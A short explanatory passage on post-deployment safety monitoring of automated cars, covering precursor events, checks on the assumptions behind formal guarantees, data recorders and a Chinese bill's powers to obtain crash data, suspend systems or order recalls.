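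An operator can act sooner by monitoring events that can precede a crash, such as hard braking or a guardrail's rejections. If the car has formal guarantees, the operator can also count how often the assumptions behind them fail. For example, if a proof assumes that no vehicle accelerates at more than 12 m/s², every measurement above that limit is a warning, even if nobody is hurt.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records and on someone with the power to act. China already has a mandatory standard for data recorders in automated cars. The Chinese bill would let police obtain a car's data after a crash and authorities suspend a driving system or order a recall. These powers would make a misleading safety case riskier for the manufacturer, because evidence from the road could later contradict it.

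Some failures never reach the records, such as a near miss with a pedestrian whom the car did not detect.
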